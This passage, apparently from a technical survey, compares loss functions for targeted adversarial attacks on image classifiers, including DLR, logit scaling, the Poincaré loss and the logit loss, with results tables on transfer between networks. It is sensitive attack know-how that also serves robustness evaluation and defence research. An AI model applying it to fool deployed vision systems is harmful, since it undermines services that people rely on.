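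The cost is that the loss pushes against only one competing class at a time. It also still depends on the scale of the logits, because multiplying them all by 1,000 multiplies the gradient by 1,000. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that an extreme scale could therefore still mask the gradient in principle. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes this dependence by dividing one difference of logits by another. With $z_{(1)}$ for the largest logit, $z_{(2)}$ for the second largest and so on, the targeted version is

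$$\text{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

and the attack maximises it. Adding a constant to all logits, or multiplying them by a positive one, leaves the value unchanged. The average in the denominator prevents a special failure. If the denominator were simply $z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}$, and the original class ranked first and the target class third, the loss would equal −1 whatever the logits were, and its gradient would be zero.

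DLR avoids exponential saturation, but its gradient does shrink once the target class has the highest logit, because the target logit then appears in the denominator too. Suppose the terrier example had a fourth class with a logit of 1. As the teapot logit rises from 6 to 14, with "terrier" at 4 and "spaniel" at 3, the slope of DLR with respect to the teapot logit falls from 0.125 to 0.014, a factor of 9. The slope of cross-entropy falls by a factor of about 2,500 over the same range.

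Croce and Hein compared the untargeted versions on 43 defended models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower value means a stronger attack. With their own step-size scheme, average robust accuracy was 54.0% for cross-entropy, 49.5% for the Carlini-Wagner loss and 48.5% for DLR.

### Scaling the logits to reduce the error

Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy and changed its input instead. Their loss, MIFPE (for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), multiplies all logits by

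$$c = \frac{t}{\Delta}, \qquad \Delta = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$$

before the softmax, with $t = 1$. The two highest scaled logits then always differ by 1, far from the underflow threshold. The program treats $c$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Yu and Xu chose $t = 1$ because the relative error, meaning the error divided by the true value, was smallest near there in their two-class measurements. It rose towards 100% as $t$ approached the underflow threshold, and it also rose as $t$ approached zero.

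*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* replaces this fixed value with a calculated one, $t^*$, and calls the result T-MIFPE. The analysis assumes that the rounding error is at most a fixed amount $\epsilon_{\max}$, which is $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit arithmetic. When the attack has to change the gap between the two highest logits, the relative error is then at most

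$$\delta(t) = \frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{g(t) \, \left| \nabla_x (z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}) \right|}$$

Here $g(t)$ is the weight that this gap receives in the gradient of the scaled loss. Because $t$ affects only $g$, the bound is smallest when $g$ is largest. If the class in question ranks lower, the attack must close several gaps between neighbouring ranks, and the same $g$ limits the error for each of them. The formula for $g$ depends on the type of attack and on whether the attack has succeeded yet.

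| Case | Weight $g(t)$ | Choice of $t^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, not yet successful | $c\,(1 - p_{(1)})$ | Maximum of $g$ |
| Untargeted, successful | $c\,p_{(1)}$ | $\max\{1,\ \lambda\Delta/(z_{(1)} - z_y)\}$ |
| Targeted, not yet successful | $c\,(p_{(1)} - p_t)$ | $\max\{1,\ \lambda\Delta/(z_{(1)} - z_t)\}$ |
| Targeted, successful | $c\,(1 - p_{(1)})$ | Maximum of $g$ |

The probabilities come from the scaled logits, and $\lambda$ is the underflow threshold. In the first and last cases, a larger $t$ increases $c$ but also brings $p_{(1)}$ closer to 1, so $g$ rises and then falls. Its maximum satisfies

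$$t^* = \frac{\Delta\, B\,(B-1)}{-S}, \qquad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_{(1)})}, \quad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_{(1)})\, e^{c(z_j - z_{(1)})}$$

Both sums contain $c$ and so depend on $t$, so a program has to solve the equation numerically. With two classes it reduces to $t = 1 + e^{-t}$, whose solution is about 1.28. In the two middle cases, $g$ keeps rising with $t$, so the method chooses the largest $t$ at which the original or target class's term does not underflow. The attack recomputes $t^*$ at every iteration because the logits change.

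In the terrier example, the unmodified photograph has logits of 5, 3 and 1, with "teapot" last. The third case applies, $t^*$ is about 52, and the method multiplies the logits by 26. "Terrier" then gets almost all the probability, and the attack pushes against that class alone. Once the logits are 14 for "teapot", 4 for "terrier" and 3 for "spaniel", the fourth case applies, $t^*$ is about 1.4, and the multiplier is 0.14. The gradient entry for the target class grows from 0.00006 to 0.044. The share of the push against "spaniel" rises from 27% to 46%, so the scaling changes the gradient's direction as well as its accuracy.

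The fixed error bound also overstates the error in small numbers. It suits a probability near 1, but the competing class's entry in the first table was still accurate at a margin of 20.

### What scaling gained in the experiments

The paper tested T-MIFPE only in untargeted attacks, so it gives no experimental support for its two targeted formulas. Each attack ran for 100 iterations of projected gradient descent (PGD), which is I-FGSM from a random starting point. The attacks also used momentum and a shrinking step size. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for five of the defended models, each labeled by its training method. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The last column is the lowest accuracy from a group of attacks with at least 4,900 iterations.

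| Dataset and defence | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MMA training | 95.09 | 95.33 | 95.59 | 94.91 | 94.80 | 91.40 |
| MNIST, fast adversarial training | 86.82 | 86.96 | 87.42 | 86.60 | 86.59 | 82.93 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
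| CIFAR-100, adversarial weight perturbation | 33.09 | 30.74 | 31.13 | 29.32 | 29.28 | 28.86 |

Scaling beats plain cross-entropy in every row, usually by a few points or less. Using the calculated $t^*$ adds almost no further improvement. On the three datasets, T-MIFPE was never more than 0.19 points better than MIFPE, and on two ImageNet models it was slightly worse. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so differences this small may be chance. The theory also predicts little gain in the two-class case, where $g$ is only 3.5% larger at 1.28 than at 1.

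The smaller gains probably don't come from reducing rounding errors. Yu and Xu repeated their attacks in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic on the TRADES model, whose two highest logits stay less than 10 apart. PGD's result hardly changed, and they concluded that higher precision doesn't help. But rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, so higher precision should have fixed the attack if rounding errors had caused it to fail. The gains more likely come from the changed direction. A softer softmax makes more logits contribute to the gradient, and Yu and Xu also found that the attack on this model grew stronger as more logits contributed.

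### False robustness and poor transfer

Underflow does explain the neural level sets result. This model classifies 81.3% of unmodified images correctly and 79.1% under attack, so it looks almost perfectly robust. Yu and Xu found that most of its gaps exceeded the 32-bit threshold, and many were in the thousands. Croce and Hein attacked the same defence with cross-entropy and found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no classifications, made the attack much more effective. About half of the model's apparent robustness was due to the floating-point arithmetic in the attack.

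A researcher who tests a new defence with cross-entropy alone can therefore mistake a vanishing gradient for robustness. To address this, Croce and Hein developed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. One uses targeted DLR against nine target classes, and another uses no gradients. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For 13 of the models, robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the published value.

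Poor transfer is a different problem. A targeted attack that transfers poorly has usually succeeded on its surrogate, whereas a numerical failure prevents the attack from succeeding on the model whose gradients it uses. The margins also differ greatly. Weng and colleagues found that the average margin on ResNet-50 levelled off near 10, where the error in the first table is only 0.05%, so rounding in 32-bit arithmetic is unlikely to explain that plateau. Rounding could have affected their experiment with doubled logits, where a margin of 10 becomes 20 and the target class's entry can round to zero.

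Adversarial examples computed on another model can reveal that an attack failed for numerical reasons, because hiding a model's gradient does not protect it against them. Carlini and Wagner computed adversarial examples with a large $\kappa$ on an ordinary network, and these also fooled the distilled network.

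## The Poincaré distance loss

Li and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss that measures the distance between the surrogate's output and the target class in the Poincaré ball, where distances grow without limit towards the edge. They placed the target class just inside the edge, so the gradient should grow rather than shrink as the output approaches it.

### Distances inside the ball

The Poincaré ball is a model of hyperbolic space, a geometry with constant negative curvature. It consists of all points that lie less than 1 from the centre by ordinary (Euclidean) distance, but the distance between two points $u$ and $v$ follows a different formula:

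$$d(u, v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\|u - v\|^2}{(1 - \|u\|^2)(1 - \|v\|^2)}\right)$$

Here $\|u\|$ is the Euclidean distance of $u$ from the centre, and arcosh is the inverse hyperbolic cosine. For large $x$, $\operatorname{arcosh}(x)$ is close to $\ln(2x)$. As a point nears the edge, its factor in the denominator approaches zero and the distance becomes very large. The table shows this for a point that moves outward from the centre.

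| Euclidean distance from the centre | Poincaré distance from the centre | Growth rate of the Poincaré distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 5.29 | 100.5 |
| 0.999 | 7.60 | 1,000.5 |
| 0.9999 | 9.90 | 10,000.5 |

Each tenfold reduction of the remaining gap adds about 2.3 to the distance and makes the growth rate about ten times larger.

Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, had already used the ball to represent trees of concepts, with the root near the centre and the leaves near the edge, where there is more room. Before each update, they multiply the ordinary gradient by $(1 - \|\theta\|^2)^2/4$, where $\theta$ is the point's position, to correct for the ball's geometry. This factor is 0.25 at the centre and about 0.0001 at a distance of 0.99, so it more than cancels the gradient's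 steep growth near the edge. Li and colleagues leave the correction out because they want this growth.

### From logits to a loss

A vector of logits usually lies far outside the ball, so the loss first divides it by its $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the logits' absolute values. In the last stage of the terrier example, the logits are 14 for "teapot", 4 for "terrier" and 3 for "spaniel". Their sum is 21, so the normalised vector is (0.667, 0.190, 0.143).

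The target is a one-hot label, a vector with a 1 for the target class and a 0 for every other class. It lies exactly on the edge, infinitely far from every point inside, so the loss subtracts a small constant $\xi = 0.0001$ from each entry and replaces negative results with zero. For "teapot" this gives (0.9999, 0, 0). With $z$ for the logits and $e_t$ for the one-hot label, the complete definition is

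$$L_{Po} = d(u, v), \qquad u = \frac{z}{\sum_k |z_k|}, \qquad v = \max\{e_t - \xi,\ 0\}$$

As the teapot logit rises from 6 to 14, the loss falls from 9.53 to 8.81. When the attack uses several surrogates, it averages their logits before normalising them. The full method, Po+Trip, adds a triplet term, weighted by 0.01, that pushes the image away from its original class.

Because the logits are normalised, the Poincaré loss depends on each logit's share of the total. Unlike cross-entropy, it therefore changes when every logit rises by 10 but not when every logit doubles.

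### Does the gradient grow near the target class?

The factor $1 - \|v\|^2$ is only about 0.0002, so the fraction inside the arcosh is usually in the thousands and the logarithm is an accurate substitute:

$$L_{Po} \approx 9.90 + \ln \|u - v\|^2 - \ln(1 - \|u\|^2)$$

$$\nabla_u L_{Po} \approx \frac{2(u - v)}{\|u - v\|^2} + \frac{2u}{1 - \|u\|^2}$$

The constant $\xi$ affects little besides the 9.90 figure. Zhao and colleagues give it as 0.00001, and so does thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.tta*, an open implementation of Po+Trip. This smaller value raises the loss by about 2.3 but barely changes the gradient.

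If $u$ moves in a straight line from the centre towards the target point, this gradient has length $2/(1 - \|u\|^2)$, which is the growth rate in the table above. So for the normalised vector, Li and colleagues are right that the gradient grows near the target.

But the attack can move $u$ only by changing the logits. Write $N$ for the sum of their absolute values and $u_t = z_t/N$ for the target class's share. As long as the target logit is positive,

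$$\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial z_t} = \frac{1 - u_t}{N}$$

so the share responds less and less to the target logit as it approaches 1. This largely offsets the growth. In the terrier example, the absolute values of the logit gradient's entries add up to 0.35 when the teapot logit is 6 and to 0.31 when it is 14. The Poincaré loss does avoid cross-entropy's vanishing gradient here, but its own gradient doesn't grow.

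With 1,000 classes, the normalised vector never gets near the edge. The next table uses invented logits. It shows the values for the original and target classes. Of the other 998 logits, half are +2 and half are −2.

| Original logit | Target logit | Distance of $u$ from centre | Loss | Gradient entry, target class | Sum of absolute entries, all other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 0.033 | 9.904 | −0.00099 | 0.0009 |
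| 10 | 10 | 0.032 | 9.896 | −0.00099 | 0.0049 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.033 | 9.886 | −0.00098 | 0.0097 |
| 8 | 40 | 0.037 | 9.866 | −0.00096 | 0.0191 |

In the third row, the surrogate is practically certain of the target class, yet the target logit makes up only 1% of the total. For the ball's geometry to double the gradient, $u$ would have to lie about 0.71 from the centre. The absolute values of the other 999 logits would then have to sum to about 8, but they sum to 2,004. The choice of ±2 isn't critical, because with ±0.2 $u$ would still lie only about 0.1 from the centre.

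This close to the centre, the ball hardly matters, and the loss is nearly a linear function of the target's share:

$$L_{Po} \approx 9.90 - \frac{2 z_t}{\sum_k |z_k|}$$

The target class's gradient entry is therefore close to $-2/N$ throughout, whereas the cross-entropy gradient would shrink by a factor of about 70,000 from the first row to the third.

The last column grows because of the division by $N$. The attack can raise the target's share by shrinking the other logits in magnitude, and this has a larger effect when the target logit is large. The loss therefore pushes every other logit towards zero, lowering the positive ones and raising the negative ones. Raising a strongly negative logit narrows the target's margin over that class, which doesn't help the attack.

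In the invented example, the entries for the other classes grow, which is compatible with the mild growth of the pixel gradient that Li and colleagues measured on real networks. The example cannot be used to predict the size of that growth, because the pixel gradients of a thousand logits may partly cancel and the surrogates' sensitivity to the pixels may change during the attack. But if real logits are at all like those in the example, the steep region near the edge does not cause the growth.

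### Results on held-out networks

Li and colleagues tested the loss with six ordinary networks, three from the Inception family and three ResNets. They computed each adversarial image on five of them and tested it on the sixth. In a second test, they added three adversarially trained networks and held out each of these in turn, computing the images on the remaining eight networks, including the other two adversarially trained ones. The table gives targeted success rates (%) on the held-out network when the loss has the Poincaré term but not the triplet term.

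| Held-out network | DI, cross-entropy | DI, Poincaré | TI, cross-entropy | TI, Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, average of six | 29.1 | 35.9 | 30.6 | 38.3 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3, version 1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3, version 2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 10.4 | 12.9 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 7.7 |

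With diverse inputs, the rate rose on all six ordinary networks, by 4.7 to 9.0 percentage points. The Poincaré term accounts for most of the full method's gain, since adding the triplet term raised the diverse-input average only from 35.9% to 38.0%.

Against adversarially trained networks, the loss helped much less than gradient smoothing did. With diverse inputs, it raised success on the eight surrogates from 72–76% to 86–89%, but the rate on the held-out network never exceeded 1.5%. Better optimisation on the surrogates helped little when the held-out network responded to different features of the image.

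The surrogate results also cast doubt on the explanation for the gain. In the test on ordinary networks, the cross-entropy attack with diverse inputs reached the target class on its own surrogates for 81.2% of images, compared with 85.2% for the Poincaré loss. About a fifth of the images had therefore not crossed the decision boundary, and cross-entropy's gradient does not vanish before that point. At least part of the gain must come from faster early progress. Part may also come from the different momentum rules in the paper's printed formulas.

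### The overshooting objection

Zhao and colleagues object that growing gradients make the attack overshoot the minimum of the loss. Their main evidence is a test with four dissimilar networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3), using three as surrogates and the fourth as victim. Po+Trip did worse than cross-entropy in some cases. They suggest that combining such different surrogates makes the loss surface less smooth, which would make overshooting more harmful. Weng and colleagues repeated the test in 2023, and Po+Trip again did worse than cross-entropy.

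The poor results are therefore reproducible, but overshooting is a doubtful explanation for them, since the attack takes sign steps. Growing gradients could still harm the attack by making its steps less steady if momentum accumulates them without normalisation, as it does in the thu-ml implementation. Successive gradients may well differ more in direction when the surrogates are dissimilar, but neither group tested the momentum explanation by running Po+Trip with and without normalisation.

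One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggests that the direction of the gradient matters more than its size. They started from random noise, removed momentum and allowed perturbations of any size, so no budget could stop an attack from overshooting. The targeted success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 was 69.3% with cross-entropy and 88.1% with Po+Trip. If the attack still used only the sign of the gradient at each step, the gradient's size could not have affected the result, so the whole advantage of Po+Trip came from direction.

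Results with a single surrogate do not fit the objection well either. In the standard 300-iteration test, Po+Trip raised the success rate over cross-entropy from 42.6% to 54.7% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the target, but lowered it from 19.4% to 14.7% when the two networks were swapped. The loss can therefore do worse than cross-entropy even with one surrogate, depending on the network.

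Zhao and colleagues also plotted the loss and found that Po+Trip's stayed almost unchanged, with a small oscillation. By the approximation above, the curve would be flat even for a successful attack, so its flatness doesn't by itself show that the attack was bouncing around a minimum. In the invented example, the loss falls by only 0.4% while the target logit rises from 2 to 40. The random resizing of diverse inputs could explain the oscillation.

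Weng and colleagues offer a rival explanation based on the logit margin. On ResNet-50, Po+Trip's margin levelled off much as cross-entropy's did, but slightly later, and then all the logits fell together. They credit this delay for Po+Trip's slightly better transfer to VGG-16. The formula allows this decline because the loss stays the same if all logits shrink in proportion. A plateau without a vanishing gradient also suggests that something else can stop the margin from growing.

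Re-implementations also add uncertainty. In thu-ml's code, the triplet term has the opposite sign from the published formula, so a weak result from that code would not necessarily count against the original method. Wang and colleagues' 2026 review is more favourable, crediting Po+Trip with an improvement over standard logit-based losses. However, they find that its transfer remains limited without feature mixing, which blends features of other images into the surrogate's intermediate layers.

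### What a short test on similar networks could hide

Zhao and colleagues repeated the original 20-iteration experiment on the same six ordinary networks, with all three additions to I-FGSM, but ran it for more iterations. The table gives the average targeted success rate (%) on the held-out network.

| Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6 | 87.7 |
| Po+Trip | 56.8 | 84.4 |

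Po+Trip led on all six networks after 20 iterations but trailed the slower loss on all six after 100. A test that stops at 20 iterations mostly measures how quickly an attack progresses.

The similarity of the networks also weakens the test. When ResNet-101 is the victim, the surrogates include ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, so a perturbation that exploits peculiarities of the ResNet design still counts as a successful transfer. After 100 iterations, both losses had success rates above 80% on every held-out network, which leaves little room for a difference between them. On Google's image recognition service, whose architecture is unknown, images computed on the four dissimilar networks were classified as the target in 8 of 100 cases with Po+Trip and 7 with cross-entropy.

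## The logit loss

Zhao and colleagues proposed a simpler replacement for cross-entropy. Their logit loss leaves out the softmax and is just the target class's logit with a minus sign:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{logit}}}{\partial z_t} = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{logit}}}{\partial z_i} = 0 \ \text{ for } i \neq t$$

The slope of the logit loss with respect to the target logit is −1 whether the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 1% or 99.99%. The size of the pixel gradient, $-\nabla_x z_t$, still depends on how strongly the target logit responds to the pixels of the current image.

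The table shows five iterations of the attack on the terrier photograph. For simplicity, the teapot logit rises by 3 each time, while "terrier" stays at 4 and "spaniel" at 3. The slopes are with respect to the teapot logit.

| Iteration | Teapot logit | Cross-entropy loss | Cross-entropy slope | Logit loss | Logit-loss slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.41 | −0.910 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.41 | −0.335 | −5 | −1 |
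| 3 | 8 | 0.025 | −0.024 | −8 | −1 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.0012 | −0.0012 | −11 | −1 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.00006 | −0.00006 | −14 | −1 |

If momentum adds up these slopes, the fifth iteration contributes 0.005% of the total with cross-entropy and 20% with the logit loss. Normalised momentum and a plain sign step both remove this difference, so the gradients of the two losses then differ only in direction. Both losses pull the image towards the target class, but cross-entropy also pushes it away from the strongest competing classes.

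### From 20 iterations to 300

Earlier work on targeted transfer usually stopped after 20 iterations or fewer, as was common for untargeted attacks. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, attribute this partly to a belief that longer attacks overfit to the surrogate. In their own tests at a fixed step size, however, more iterations improved transfer until it plateaued.

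The table gives targeted success rates (%) from Zhao and colleagues' standard test for five of the 12 pairs of networks, and the average of all 12.

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy, 20 / 100 / 300 iterations | Logit loss, 20 / 100 / 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
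| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | 6.1 / 9.1 / 9.9 | 8.3 / 19.7 / 22.7 |

The logit loss leads cross-entropy by about 2 points on average after 20 iterations and by about 13 after 300. Cross-entropy also improves after 20 iterations, but it gains less than a point after the hundredth. Attacks generated on Inception-v3 don't transfer well with either loss.

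In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran the same 12 pairs three times with both losses. After 300 iterations, their averages were all within 2 points of the original figures.

Zhao and colleagues argue that attacks should run until they converge, because comparing unfinished optimisations can rank the methods wrongly and a real attacker has no reason to stop at 20 iterations. In their setup, 300 iterations took about three seconds per image. Later work adopted the longer runs. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) states that a targeted attack needs about 300 iterations to converge, compared with about 10 for an untargeted one.

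### Several surrogates and low-ranked targets

The advantage almost disappears when the surrogates resemble the victim. In the test on six Inception and ResNet networks, the logit loss averaged 57.8% to cross-entropy's 51.6% after 20 iterations, and 88.1% to 87.7% after 100.

The gap between cross-entropy and the logit loss is large again when the networks are dissimilar. Wei and colleagues used three of the four standard networks as surrogates and the fourth as the victim. After 300 iterations, cross-entropy averaged 38.5% and the logit loss 65.9%. Inception-v3 was again the hardest victim, at 16.1% with cross-entropy and 29.1% with the logit loss.

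Zhao and colleagues also varied how highly the surrogate ranked the target class for the unmodified photograph. The table gives targeted success rates (%).

| Rank of the target class | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| 10th | 76.7 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| 200th | 49.7 | 58.4 | 75.0 |
| 500th | 43.1 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| 800th | 37.0 | 49.1 | 65.1 |
| 1,000th | 25.1 | 38.2 | 52.8 |

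Cross-entropy works better than the logit loss when the target class starts in second place. The main obstacle is then probably the original class, and only cross-entropy directly lowers its score. When the target starts at a lower rank, the image needs many more features of the target class, and the logit loss does about twice as well as cross-entropy for the lowest-ranked target.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split on Google's image recognition service, which returned at most ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. They counted a targeted attack as successful if the target class or a close equivalent appeared among the labels. The logit loss succeeded on 18 of 100 images, more than twice as many as cross-entropy or Po+Trip, but it removed the correct label no more often than cross-entropy did.

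### Why long attacks keep improving

Zhao and colleagues attribute the logit loss's better transfer to its constant slope. They found that the target logit kept rising throughout the attack and reached a very high value. Cross-entropy and the logit loss both fooled the surrogate every time, but the victim gave the target class much higher confidence and a much higher rank under the logit loss. Weng and colleagues likewise found that the logit margin leveled off with cross-entropy but not with the logit loss.

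But a constant slope can't be the full explanation when an attack normalises its gradients and takes sign steps. The gradient of the Carlini-Wagner loss also doesn't shrink until the target class leads by the chosen margin $\kappa$. If avoiding a vanishing gradient were enough, the Carlini-Wagner loss should transfer as well as the logit loss.

The Carlini-Wagner loss transferred consistently worse than the logit loss. In an earlier preprint, Zhao and colleagues report an average shortfall of 20% for images computed on ResNet-50. Raising $\kappa$ helped only up to a point, and removing it altogether did no better than a well-chosen value. Early in the attack, the Carlini-Wagner loss did worse than even cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it keeps the target logit from rising as far as it could because it also pushes against the strongest competing class.

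This suggests that the direction of the gradient matters more than its size. Cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss both lower the logits of competing classes, and the main competitors can change from one iteration to the next. The logit loss only raises the target logit, so successive gradients are more likely to add up, and each randomly resized copy of the image can refine the same set of features. No experiment has isolated this effect, but it would explain why the logit loss uses late iterations better even when gradient size has no influence.

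This account fits a test with universal perturbations, which are single patterns that each change the output for many images. Zhao and colleagues computed one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, starting from a uniformly grey image, and added each one to all 1,000 photographs. For VGG-16, these patterns produced the target class in 65.9% of cases with the logit loss and 20.1% with cross-entropy. For ResNet-50, the figures were 22.8% and 9.2%. A pattern computed on a grey image can't depend on the details of any particular photograph, so it has to contain features of the target class.

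### Comparison with trained generators

When Zhao and colleagues published their results, the strongest targeted attacks required training extra networks. TTP (transferable targeted perturbations) trains a generator for each target class. The generator learns to produce perturbations that make the surrogate's features for an image match its features for real images of that class. The logit attack needs neither training nor images of the target class.

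Zhao and colleagues compared the two on ten target classes, first with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and then with four ResNets. The table gives targeted success rates (%).

| Budget | Attack | DenseNet-121, one surrogate | VGG-16, one surrogate | DenseNet-121, four surrogates | VGG-16, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | TTP | 79.6 | 78.6 | 92.9 | 89.6 |
| 16 | Logit loss | 75.9 | 72.5 | 99.4 | 97.7 |
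| 8 | TTP | 37.5 | 46.7 | 63.2 | 66.2 |
| 8 | Logit loss | 44.5 | 46.8 | 92.6 | 87.0 |

The paper's claim that a simple attack beats the resource-intensive ones is therefore too broad. With one surrogate and the usual perturbation budget, TTP beat the logit loss by 4 to 6 points. The logit loss did much better with four surrogates, and its performance fell less than TTP's when the budget was halved. Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP depends on drawing recognisable patterns of the target class, which a small budget restricts.

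The methods also differ in how much computation they need. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) notes that TTP needs a dedicated generator for every pair of surrogate and target class, so covering ImageNet would take 1,000 generators per surrogate. But once trained, a generator can perturb a new image without running hundreds of iterations.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the logit loss with FDA, a method that trains small classifiers to recognise the target class from the surrogate's intermediate layers. FDA's code was not public, so they compared the methods only on perturbations of unlimited size. For transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the success rates were 48.1% for FDA, 54.1% for cross-entropy and 74.2% for the logit loss. Even cross-entropy outperformed FDA in this test when it ran for the same number of iterations.

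### Competing logits rise too

The logit loss has no term for competing classes. Weng and colleagues found that it considerably raised the logits of both the target class and its strongest competitors.

This is because similar classes tend to have similar weight vectors in the final layer, so features that suggest a teapot also suggest a pitcher. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6. The table shows how the two logits change when the image's features move by one unit in each of two directions.

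| Direction | Change in "teapot" | Change in "pitcher" | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards "teapot" (logit loss) | +1.00 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Towards "teapot" and away from "pitcher" | +0.45 | −0.45 | +0.89 |

The logit loss raises the target logit more than twice as fast as cross-entropy but widens the margin less than half as fast. A victim model that scores "pitcher" slightly higher might therefore classify the image as a pitcher instead of the target class. In Weng and colleagues' measurements on ResNet-50, the logit loss still ended with a larger average margin than cross-entropy, because it kept improving for much longer.

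Another property of classifiers explains why a loss without competing classes works at all. Zhang and colleagues found that the logits of an image almost always add up to nearly zero, both before and after an attack, on various networks and datasets. If they add up to exactly zero, the other 999 ImageNet logits have an average of $-z_t/999$, and the target class's average margin over them is

$$z_t + \frac{z_t}{999} \approx 1.001\, z_t$$

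Raising the target logit is then the same as raising the average margin over all other classes. This agrees with Weng and colleagues' observation that cross-entropy behaves much like the logit loss when the logits are first divided by 20, because the division spreads the gradient over many more classes.

However, the average hides changes in the classes that matter most. An attack can raise it by lowering hundreds of logits that were already far too low to affect the prediction, even while the logit for "pitcher" or the original class rises.

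### An unbounded loss in a weighted sum

The logit loss has no minimum value, which complicates combining it with other terms. Wei and colleagues encountered this with their self-universality attack. They had observed that perturbations that also work on other images tend to transfer better, and they wanted to achieve this without using other images. At each iteration, their attack crops a random tenth of the photograph, enlarges it to full size and adds the same perturbation to it. The total loss combines the classification loss $J$ for both versions with a term that rewards similar intermediate features:

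$$J(x + \delta) + J(\hat{x} + \delta) - \lambda \cdot \cos\big(f_l(x + \delta),\, f_l(\hat{x} + \delta)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\hat{x}$ is the enlarged crop, $f_l$ gives the features at layer $l$, and $\lambda$ is 0.001. The table gives average targeted success rates (%) after 300 iterations.

| Classification loss | One surrogate, original | One surrogate, self-universality | Three surrogates, original | Three surrogates, self-universality |
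|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9.8 | 17.4 | 38.5 | 54.5 |
| Logit loss | 22.6 | 25.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |

With three surrogates, the method adds 16 points when combined with cross-entropy but only about 3 when combined with the logit loss. Wei and colleagues explain that the logit loss can fall without limit while the cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so the logit loss outweighs the similarity term.

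The attack uses only the gradients of the terms, not their values, but the same argument applies to gradients. Late in an attack with cross-entropy, the slope can fall to about 0.001, the same as $\lambda$, and the similarity term may then start to have a noticeable effect on the image. With the logit loss, the slope stays at 1, so the similarity term's effect remains small by comparison.

The choice of $\lambda$ may also explain some of the difference. Wei and colleagues selected 0.001 in tests with cross-entropy, and the logit loss probably needs a larger weight. The logit loss also left less room for improvement, since even without the additional term it outperformed cross-entropy with self-universality.

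More recent work still uses the logit loss in weighted sums. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, the 2025 study of remote-sensing images, adds a term that penalises fine-grained noise, because networks differ in how they respond to it.

### The balanced logit loss

*On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) identifies a more specific weakness. Since the logit loss does nothing to suppress the original class, that class's logit may rise along with the target logit, which the paper calls unbalanced optimisation and blames for low transfer. Its balanced logit loss therefore takes both logits into account. A simplified loss of this type, given here as an illustration and not as the paper's own formula, is

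$$L = -z_t + \lambda z_y$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attack pushes the original class down. The slope for the target logit is still −1, and the slope for the original logit is $\lambda$, so neither vanishes. With $\lambda = 0$, this is the logit loss. With $\lambda = 1$, its gradient matches that of the Carlini-Wagner loss for as long as the original class is the strongest competitor and the margin is below $\kappa$. When another class overtakes the original one, the Carlini-Wagner loss switches to the new competitor, whereas this loss keeps pushing against the original class.

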